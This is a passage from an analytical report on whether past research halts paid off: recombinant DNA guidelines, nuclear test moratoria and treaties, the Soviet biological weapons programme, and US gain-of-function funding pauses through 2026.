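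Private funding alone did not exempt researchers from the rules. Biogen and Lilly were paying for human insulin research by Harvard and UCSF scientists, but both universities received federal grants and had to follow the guidelines in all their laboratories. Genentech itself used Boyer's UCSF laboratory for its somatostatin work. Genentech's main advantage was therefore the synthetic gene, which the guidelines did not cover even at a university. A rule that applied to every company but exempted synthetic DNA would have barely affected Genentech's insulin project.

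The moved work was probably no more dangerous overall, and some of it was safer. Gilbert worked under stricter containment than he would have used at home without the rules. Precautions in France were somewhat looser, but Ullrich's experiment there was small and failed.

Scientists had worried that natural animal DNA might contain hidden virus genes, one of the dangers the guidelines addressed. Genentech's method avoided this danger by using a synthetic gene of known sequence. Both methods, however, were meant to produce bacteria that made insulin. Nobody found that such bacteria were harmful, but if they had been, they would have been more likely to escape from a laboratory with minimal precautions than from Porton Down.

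Suppose, using invented figures, that all the human insulin work moved (S = 1), the moved work was a fifth as dangerous (h = 0.2), and the lost protection was 10% of the original risk (B = 0.1). The break-even sum is 0.3, so risk falls by 70% even though the rule stopped no work.

The clearest safety breach came from people the guidelines did bind. In 1977 Ullrich, a San Francisco researcher, used an uncertified plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene. Stern writes that the team stopped when its director learned of the mistake, but Yi writes that the team discovered it on 4 February and kept studying the clones for about another month. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The breach may not have added much risk, though, since Genentech's collaborators used the same plasmid later that year.

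### Why the NIH relaxed the guidelines

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. Biologists also learned in these years that the genes of higher organisms contain introns, stretches that a cell has to cut out of its copy of the gene before it can make the protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so natural animal genes were less likely to work in them.

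On 22 December 1978 the NIH issued new guidelines that lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some. They also gave the public a larger role. The NIH advisory committee grew from its original 14 members, all scientists, to 25, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public health or public attitudes. After that, the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months, and from January 1980 companies could voluntarily submit their work for review.

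The first major relaxation relied heavily on expert judgement. The NIH proposed its formal programme of risk-assessment experiments four months later, in April 1979. Later experience supported the decision. Talbot wrote in 1983 that scientists had produced millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without demonstrating any hazard. If each clone had carried an independent 3-in-a-million chance of causing a noticeable illness, the chance of seeing no illness after a million clones would have been about 5%. However, this record is weaker evidence about the experiments that worried people most, because the NIH had prohibited them or kept them under tighter containment.

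### Companies that chose Cambridge

Private companies could avoid a city's rules by moving to the next town, and some in California did. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly because it feared public demands for regulation elsewhere. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville adopted rules too, Cetus stayed, hoping the town would not enforce them.

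Events in Massachusetts were different. When Biogen was looking for an American laboratory in 1980, an investor warned about the restrictions in Cambridge. But Scheffler found company documents in which Biogen's American scientific advisers said it had to be near MIT or Harvard. An executive noted that "the battle" had already been fought in Cambridge, while nobody knew what nearby towns would decide.

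The city had accidentally repealed its 1977 rules in 1978. Biogen helped negotiate a new ordinance instead of taking advantage of the repeal, and the council passed it 8–1 in April 1981. The company accepted inspections and the cost of complying, but resisted having to seek a new permit every year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the building.

Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and the city seemed ready to ban recombinant DNA research altogether. The company then opened a laboratory in Boston, where protests led to a new ordinance, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. For these companies, a city with known rules was better than one that might impose them after construction had started.

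Scheffler argues that historians have paid too much attention to university scientists, who disliked outside regulation, and too little to companies that needed loans and building permits. Banks wanted proof that a biotechnology company had the city's approval. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had recombinant DNA rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

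This doesn't show that the rules attracted the companies. Cambridge had two leading universities, and their scientists wanted to work nearby, so the city had something like a chokepoint. A town without that attraction might have lost the business. The *New York Times* reported in 1982 that the industry had grown quickly in California because its rules were less strict than those in Massachusetts towns.

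### Was the caution justified?

The National Library of Medicine says that the pause slowed progress only briefly, and that common rules then helped the work proceed safely and calmed the public. The insulin race gives this view some support, since Genentech succeeded about two years after the guidelines appeared. Even if the rules delayed human insulin by a few months, most patients had animal insulin in the meantime.

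James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and a signatory of the Berg letter, came to regret supporting the pause. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, he campaigned from 1975 against any law to regulate the research. His view of the size of the danger has some merit, but in 1974 nobody had much evidence either way, and the Falmouth meeting came nearly three years after the letter. Most of the reassuring evidence came while scientists were working under the guidelines, so the voluntary pause did more to allow time for writing rules than to settle how dangerous the work was.

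Another complaint is that the people who judged the danger wanted to continue the research. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". At the start of the Asilomar meeting, David Baltimore excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from the discussion. The organisers had considered inviting the MIT biologist Ethan Signer but decided against it after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the research.

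Money was also involved. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter asking others to wait. Cohen argued that Stanford could use the patent to make companies follow the safety guidelines. Yi, writing for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, is unconvinced. He thinks the moratorium was well intended but failed to deal with the commercial interests already forming, and he cites the breach at UCSF as a sign that the technology was not under effective control.

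The Cambridge review board is the best evidence that self-interest did not determine the scientists' conclusion about safety. Its members did not depend on the research for their careers, and they reached much the same conclusion. They wrote in their report that they had never considered whether a ban would drive researchers away. However, they relied on expert witnesses, and Cambridge Day says the research's supporters presented a more polished case, so the board's verdict is only a partial check on the scientists' view of the danger. The board also set aside what it called the "philosophical issues," so its verdict is not a check on the scientists' decision to leave other questions out.

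### What would show whether the pause paid

The danger proved small, but the pause may still have been a good decision in 1974. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the delay did 1 unit of harm, that a serious accident would have done 1,000, and that rules written during the pause would have prevented half of such accidents. The pause would then have prevented more harm than it caused, on average, if the chance of an accident without those rules was more than 0.2%. To judge the decision fairly, a historian would need estimates of that chance from people who did not yet know the danger was small.

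A historian would also need to know how soon the same rules would have appeared without the pause. If the NIH would have issued them six months later, the pause added only six months of protection. To estimate how much the pause slowed research, researchers could list the experiments that scientists deferred, find out when somebody did them, and compare the delay with progress in a similar field that had no pause.

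Health records could help show whether containment made laboratories safer. The Cambridge ordinance required institutions to investigate unusual illnesses and, as far as possible, test their workers for escaped bacteria. Comparable tests at companies outside the rules would show whether their workers picked up the bacteria more often. Even if none of them fell ill, the difference would roughly measure how much containment those companies had given up.

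## Do rivals stop too? Nuclear tests and biological weapons

A government that stops dangerous work at home usually wants its rivals to stop too, and it needs a way to check whether they have. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop two kinds of military work, one much easier to detect than the other. Instruments can pick up a large nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Neither country tested a nuclear weapon in the air after signing a treaty in 1963. Both also signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

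### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they had already planned, so the Soviet Union started again that autumn. All three governments then said they would stop testing while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva, starting on 31 October. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped too.

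Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* counts 116 explosions in 1958, more than twice as many as the year before, because the testing countries hurried to finish their work before a moratorium. There were none in 1959. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and two more that year.

No treaty bound the three governments. President Eisenhower said at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume, citing the tension over Berlin and the French tests. It set off 59 explosions before the end of the year, 57 of them in the air. The explosion on 30 October, still the largest ever, had a yield of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States resumed underground tests within about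 two weeks of the Soviet announcement and tests in the air the following April. There were 178 tests worldwide in 1962, the most in any year.

Nuclear explosions averaged about 74 a year from 1958 to 1962, including the rush before the moratorium and the surge after it, compared with 55 in 1957. Much of the testing had moved to an earlier or later date. But the annual number had been rising quickly before 1958, so the total might have been higher without a moratorium.

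Each side could immediately detect when the other resumed testing, but not when it was preparing to. Khrushchev had told his weapons designers in July that tests would resume in the autumn. The United States had not made similar preparations and needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests. The country that took the moratorium more seriously was therefore at a greater disadvantage when it ended, even though neither side had tested in secret.

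### Banning what others could detect

Nuclear tests leave different traces depending on where they take place. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris, which winds carry across borders. In September 1949, an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected debris from the first Soviet bomb days after the test. Sound from an underwater explosion can cross an ocean. The United States launched the first Vela satellites in October 1963 to detect X-rays and gamma rays from tests in space. An underground explosion shakes the ground as an earthquake does, and seismologists at the time could not always tell the two apart.

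The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three, and they never agreed on a number. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground. The treaty covered the tests that each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

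The table uses Fedchenko's count, which includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The few underwater explosions are in the columns for air.

| Countries | In the air, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | In the air, 1964–2017 | Underground, 1964–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 457 | 136 | 0 | 1,199 |
| France and China | 4 | 5 | 69 | 177 |
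| India, Pakistan, North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The three original signatories complied with the treaty but set off twice as many nuclear explosions after it as before. The United States averaged about 24 a year from 1951 to 1958 and about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. Some Soviet underground explosions were for civil purposes, but the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that the overwhelming majority of all tests aimed to develop weapons or study their effects.

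The treaty did much more to limit fallout. Carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, occurs naturally, but nuclear explosions in the air also produce it. By the time the treaty took effect, testing had nearly doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere. By the mid-1970s more than half of the excess had left the air, mostly into the oceans and living things. Any long break in testing would therefore have led to the same decline, even without a treaty. But a few more years of testing at the 1962 rate would have pushed the level up again.

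Underground tests release very little fallout if the rock contains the explosion, according to the United Nations, though some vented a good deal of radioactive debris at the surface. The break-even test gives different results for fallout and for the arms race. If every test moved underground (S = 1) and released 2% as much fallout as it would have in the air (h = 0.02), with no loss of protection, the danger from fallout would drop by 98%. For the arms race, an underground test was about as useful to a weapons designer as one in the air, so h was close to 1 and the treaty achieved little.

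France and China stayed outside the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, when Australia and New Zealand were suing it at the International Court of Justice, and China continued until 1980. These 69 explosions slowed the decline in fallout, but they were not work displaced by the treaty, because both countries had wanted the bomb before it and would almost certainly have tested anyway.

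### When one country stopped first

Several countries later stopped testing visibly and on their own. Britain paused between 1965 and 1974, and the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* describes the pause as unilateral. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out a combined 457 tests from 1966 to 1973. Britain was a minor nuclear power, so perhaps there was no reason to expect its pause to influence them.

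The Soviet Union's own pause is better evidence. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States carried out 14 tests in 1986, while the Soviet Union carried out none. Gorbachev ended the pause early in 1987, and the Soviet Union set off 23 explosions that year.

The next attempt to halt nuclear testing went better. Russia has not tested since October 1990, and the United States stopped in September 1992. Britain had to stop as well, because since 1962 it had tested only at the American site in Nevada. It was the only foreign country that depended on that site. France paused in 1992 but carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996. China carried out seven between 1993 and 1996 before it stopped.

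The United States ignored Gorbachev's halt but joined a later one in 1992. Visibility cannot explain the difference, because Gorbachev's halt was just as visible as the later ones. By 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the American armed forces had much less need for new kinds of warhead. Seeing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to follow, but a government that still wants the weapons may carry on anyway.

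The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has not taken effect because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, the only countries known to have tested since 1996 are India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which signed.

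Work on nuclear weapons has continued without test explosions. American laboratories use computer models, powerful lasers and experiments with amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction. They can check their models against the results of 1,030 past tests, while China has results from only 45. A ban on test explosions therefore helps preserve the American lead. Losey (2025, *Experts*) reported that specialists expected other countries to resume testing if the United States did, and to use the chance to catch up.

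### The test ban in 2026

At the end of October 2025, President Trump ordered the US Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is the one that tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests. Later remarks by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

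American officials have since made clear that explosive tests are possible. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said the United States was ready to match low-yield tests that it accuses China and Russia of conducting (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Both countries deny the accusations. Yeaw ruled out a return to huge explosions in the air. In March another official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Reuters, 2026, *State Dept*), but he did not rule out underground explosions.

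The dispute is about explosions near the limit of what monitors can detect. The treaty's monitoring organisation already runs a worldwide network of seismic stations, which easily detected North Korea's largest test in September 2017. The shallow depth, the pattern of the waves and the closeness to earlier test sites pointed to an explosion. But seismic waves do not show whether an explosion is nuclear, so monitors also look for radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of the ground. They found it after the North Korean tests of 2006 and 2013 but not after those of 2009 and 2016, and the 2017 results were ambiguous. Estimates of the 2017 bomb's yield ranged from 50 kilotons to a megaton. Observers can therefore be practically certain that a country has tested a weapon and still know little about it.

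The test that the United States accuses China of conducting on 22 June 2020 would have been far smaller than North Korea's. Yeaw cited a signal of magnitude 2.75 from a station in Kazakhstan. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the signal was about 2,000 times weaker than the North Korean one. He thought China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Robert Floyd, who heads the monitoring organisation, said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but added that its network can detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion in satellite images of China's test site.

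A cavity muffles a nuclear test because the empty space around the explosion reduces the energy that passes to the rock, as MK.ru's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026) explains. The outlet reported on 1 October 2026 that American scientists had imitated such a test in a Nevada tunnel, using chemical explosives and radioactive tracers. They recorded it with seismometers, infrasound detectors, electromagnetic sensors and gas samplers, and will use the results to improve detection. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to the accusations against China. Better detection might settle such disputes, and so make it harder for any government to justify resuming tests with an unproven accusation.

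Closer stations can already detect explosions smaller than 500 tonnes. A Swedish scientist, Lars-Erik De Geer, proposed that xenon and barium in the air had come from two small North Korean tests in 2010. Researchers at Columbia University then examined seismic records and found that no explosion larger than one ton could have taken place in close contact with the rock. This largely ruled out the claim, though a muffled explosion could have been somewhat larger without being detected.

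### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons and limited the remaining work to defence. He did not make this conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. Between 1970 and 1972 the United States destroyed its stocks while American and foreign journalists watched. In April 1972 both countries signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It took effect in 1975.

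The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult, because laboratories need live germs to make vaccines, and the same fermenters can grow germs for medicine or weapons. Soviet scientists had worked on both vaccines and weapons in the same institutes since the 1930s. They made an anthrax vaccine that protected millions of farm animals, and they also tried to turn anthrax into a weapon.

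The Soviet programme dated from about 1928, but a much larger one began around the time of the convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision to start it between 1969 and 1971. The new programme used genetic engineering to make germs more useful as weapons than natural ones. Its civilian part, Biopreparat, posed as a pharmaceutical organisation. The arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker counted five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories that worked on biological weapons under civilian cover (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology).

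FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, describes some of the projects. In one, scientists tried to put a virus inside a bacterium so that a doctor who killed the bacterium with an antibiotic would release the virus. In another, they altered the surfaces of germs so that ordinary tests would not identify them. A planned system for delivering germs by intercontinental missile never reached testing.

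In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The plant belonged to the older military programme, not to Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union fell, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues interviewed families and plotted where the victims had been. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they identified at least 66 deaths. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and animals had died further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat could not easily explain.

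The leak killed dozens of people and stopped production at the plant, but the authorities moved the work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, so it was displaced within the Soviet Union rather than halted. Outsiders had suspected a problem for years, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect.

Outsiders eventually learned about the programme mostly from people rather than instruments. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989, and another senior scientist followed in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and had broken the convention. Russian officials later denied it again. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged that American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s was scant and often of doubtful value.

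### Did the American halt cause the Soviet expansion?

After the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme. That sequence looks bad for halts, but the US halt could have caused the expansion, made it easier, or simply come before it.

The evidence that Zilinskas collected suggests that Soviet leaders expanded their programme to catch up with the United States and prepare for a possible war with China, rather than because the American halt gave them a chance to get ahead. The Soviet armed forces thought they lagged behind the United States in military technology. A secret decree of August 1967, more than two years before Nixon's announcement, called for Soviet preparations to match what officials believed was a successful American programme.

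Soviet biologists had their own reasons. For decades the government had suppressed genetics in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theories, leaving the country far behind in biology. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. According to Pasechnik, who heard this from colleagues, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Communist Party's leaders in 1970 or early 1971 that the country needed modern biotechnology for weapons. Former colleagues also credited Ovchinnikov with saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs but that the party would fully support one weapon. The remark may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought he had been the most influential advocate.

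He could have made his argument without an American halt, and probably more easily if the United States had still been developing biological weapons openly. In the late 1960s the Soviet programme was so unproductive that, according to one of its scientists, the military considered closing it. A continuing American programme would have given the military a good reason to keep it open.

Many Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former weapons buildings that the United States was turning into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that American work was continuing. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known it had stopped, but would not necessarily have told the people making decisions. Soviet military intelligence often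 exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons.

In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. If so, the problem was that the Soviets had reason to doubt the American halt, rather than the halt itself.

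The halt may have helped the Soviet programme in one practical way. In the 1970s the United States declassified many documents from its old programme, and a later Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design described in them. The United States could have stopped the work without publishing its results.

On this evidence, the American halt mostly preceded the Soviet expansion, and little of the expansion was leakage. The lack of inspectors did make it much easier to hide. The Soviet Union might have expanded its programme anyway, perhaps even faster if the American one had continued. But the evidence has a large gap, because the government documents are still secret and the people who talked were mostly scientists without access to the highest decisions. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not resolve why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

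### How much did verification matter?

Verification probably explains part of the difference between the two cases. Weapons designers usually need a series of nuclear tests, and each test gives monitors another chance to detect the program. If monitors had an independent 50% chance of detecting each test, the chance of missing all ten in a series would be about one in a thousand. Secret biological weapons laboratories don't give outsiders these repeated chances. Soviet scientists could work in them for years without their work becoming easier to detect.

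The current accusations about nuclear testing fit this explanation too. American officials accuse China and Russia only of small or muffled explosions, which are hard to detect. An event in September 1979 fits less well. A Vela satellite recorded a flash over the southern ocean that looked like a nuclear explosion. Independent experts have found strong evidence of a test, probably by Israel with South African help, but no government has officially confirmed it, which limits the value of having detected it.

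However, the two bans also differed in how much they required members to give up. The 1963 treaty let members keep developing nuclear weapons through underground tests, so they had little to gain by cheating in the atmosphere. The biological weapons convention banned all offensive work. The Soviet Union may have kept the treaty because it gave up little by doing so, and broken the convention because it wanted biological weapons. Inspectors might have made the biological programme smaller or more expensive, but the comparison can't show that they would have stopped it.

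It is also unclear whether inspectors could have done their job. Three Russian military laboratories remain closed to outsiders. Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought Russia might have kept parts of an offensive programme, though they allowed that the situation might be better than people feared. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* finds considerable uncertainty about how much of the old programme Russia has dismantled. Even honest inspectors would have to judge how scientists intended to use germs that also have medical uses.

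A fairer test of verification would be a ban that is easy to check and requires governments to give up something they value. The 1996 nuclear test ban comes closest, because it covers underground explosions and monitors can detect all but the smallest. Nobody has confirmed a nuclear explosion by any of its signatories since they signed. But the Cold War had ended by then and the major powers had other ways to maintain their warheads, so they gave up less than they would have in 1963. If the United States, Russia or China now decides that it needs new warhead designs that computer simulations cannot validate, the ban will be harder to maintain than it has been so far.

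## Did pausing gain-of-function funding make research safer?

It is hard to tell whether halting gain-of-function research has made anyone safer, even though virologists, unlike Soviet weapons scientists, usually publish their most dangerous experiments. The United States paused federal money for some of this research in 2014, suspended a wider range of projects in 2025 and prohibited part of the field in July 2026. Each halt applied only to government money. The benefit depends mainly on how likely the halted experiments were to start a pandemic, and published estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of millions.

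### The bird flu papers and the first pauses

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. The researchers wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic naturally, but critics feared that the teams had made a virus capable of starting one.

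In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers on bird flu viruses altered to spread between ferrets. The board dropped the request in March 2012, after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. The Dutch government made Ron Fouchier, who led one of the studies, get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, an American journal.

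Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 but kept it for a year. They ended it in January 2013 in countries that had settled their rules for the research, but researchers with US funding had to wait a little longer.

The government's pause followed several accidents in 2014, none of which involved gain-of-function research. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. One of its laboratories sent out a flu sample that it had contaminated with H5N1, and a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room.

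On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for studies that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air among mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants for such studies to stop them voluntarily. Researchers could still collect and test natural viruses unless they expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous.

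The NIH identified 21 projects affected by the pause and later let at least ten of them continue, so the pause stopped at most 11. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, and much of the coronavirus work was exempt.

### Case-by-case review

During the pause, consultants wrote a risk-benefit analysis of more than 1,000 pages, and the advisory board recommended closer review of a small class of experiments. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months. From then on, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services examined projects that might create an especially dangerous pandemic virus.

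By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Very few researchers may have wanted to do such work, but the panel saw only what the funding agency sent it, so the number of reviews cannot show whether the system caught every dangerous project.

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) replaced the 2017 system and two older sets of rules with a single policy. The policy put risky research into two categories, the second for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. According to COGR, an association of research universities, the NIH would require reports every year on the first category and every six months on the second. The NIH planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025 (NIH, 2025).

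On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy and suspended federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. In instructions issued that June, which the University of Maine reproduced, the NIH said it would end support for such work by foreign organisations in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest, including unfunded collaborations.

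*Science* reported in July 2025 that the NIH had suspended dozens of projects, many of them on tuberculosis. The 2014 pause had covered only three kinds of virus, but the new definition could apply to any infectious agent or toxin.

### The prohibition of July 2026

The executive order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement policy, but they took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and officials released it on 28 July. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

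The policy lists seven outcomes that can make research dangerous, including making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which species it infects, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. A project counts as dangerous if it could seriously damage society and it seeks, achieves, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of these outcomes. The policy also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules.

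| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if a central review body finds that it does not meet the definition |
| Life-science research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after officials assess the threat and the institution's ability to manage it |

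Researchers first classify their own projects in writing. If a project might be dangerous, they and a committee at their institution weigh its risks and benefits and plan how to prevent a dangerous result. The central body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in an expedited review for an emergency or a critical national-security need. It may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declared harmless. If a declaration is false, the institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

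The boundary between prohibited and reviewable work is vague. Lawyers at Butler Snow, writing for Mondaq, called the distinction critical and noted that a list of pathogens cannot settle it. Research counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect it to produce a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", but officials did not define that likelihood numerically. Committees might disagree, for example, about whether a 1% chance is trivial. Reviewers can also weigh the benefits of research that leads to vaccines or treatments, so even the prohibited category depends on judgement.

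The policy's largest gap is privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must check all their research and report any dangerous work that other funders support, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. Institutions with no federal money have no duty to check or report, although doing nothing could count against them if they later apply for federal money. The NIH's 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA went further in this respect, because they applied to all such work at any institution with an NIH grant. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new law.

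Officials had to publish detailed guidance within 120 days, by 17 November 2026. The law firm Jones Day (2026) mentioned no such guidance in a summary of the policy published that day, and in early December it was still unclear whether any had appeared. The policy also sets a second, 180-day deadline for agency guidance, which falls in January 2027.

Projects under the 2025 suspension stay paused until the guidance and the central review body both exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Until then, the halt also applies to projects that reviewers might find acceptable.

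### Too broad or not independent enough?

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the new categories were so broad that shutting down research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, argued for investing in safer facilities and training instead. The society also thought the ambiguous wording and heavy penalties would discourage useful work.

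Some scientists who want tighter rules share the concern about wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A researcher who could lose five years of funding has reason to avoid any work near the boundary of what the rules restrict. In the break-even test, that avoidance increases the lost protection, B, without necessarily stopping additional dangerous work.

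The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, called the society's complaint "nonsense". He pointed out that an expert report had listed seven similar categories of worrying research in 2004, so scientists had had two decades to get used to them. He also approved of making researchers think through the risks before they apply for money. But the 2004 categories identified work that needed review, and a list that can safely be broad for that purpose can stop useful research if it is used to prohibit work.

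Another objection is that the agencies that fund the research still help to police it. In August 2026 the molecular biologist Alina Chan called for an independent regulator. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated the industry. The new central body must include members from outside fields such as law enforcement and ethics, and none may have conflicts of interest. However, the funding agencies set it up, and it only makes recommendations to them. It also cannot stop private work, which a regulator created by law could.

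### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby made the best-known estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They began with infections that American high-containment laboratories had reported to the government, about two for every 1,000 laboratory-years. (Ten laboratories working for a year make ten laboratory-years.) Models of flu outbreaks gave them a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an epidemic that nobody could contain. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year:

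0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012, or roughly 1 in 1,000

They then multiplied these chances by the number of people such a pandemic might kill, and estimated that each laboratory-year of work with a new pandemic flu virus would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Nearly all laboratory-years would cause no deaths, but a single accident could kill many millions.

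Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that his laboratory was much safer than those in Lipsitch and Inglesby's data. His staff worked with sealed cabinets and respirators, and had access to vaccines, antiviral drugs and quarantine. Allowing for these precautions, he estimated that a laboratory infection would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is 3 million to 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates.

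Most of the gap comes from how each side treated the precautions. Fouchier reasonably objected that averages from ordinary high-containment laboratories may overstate the danger at an unusually careful one. But multiplying the effects of several precautions gives the right answer only if the precautions fail independently.

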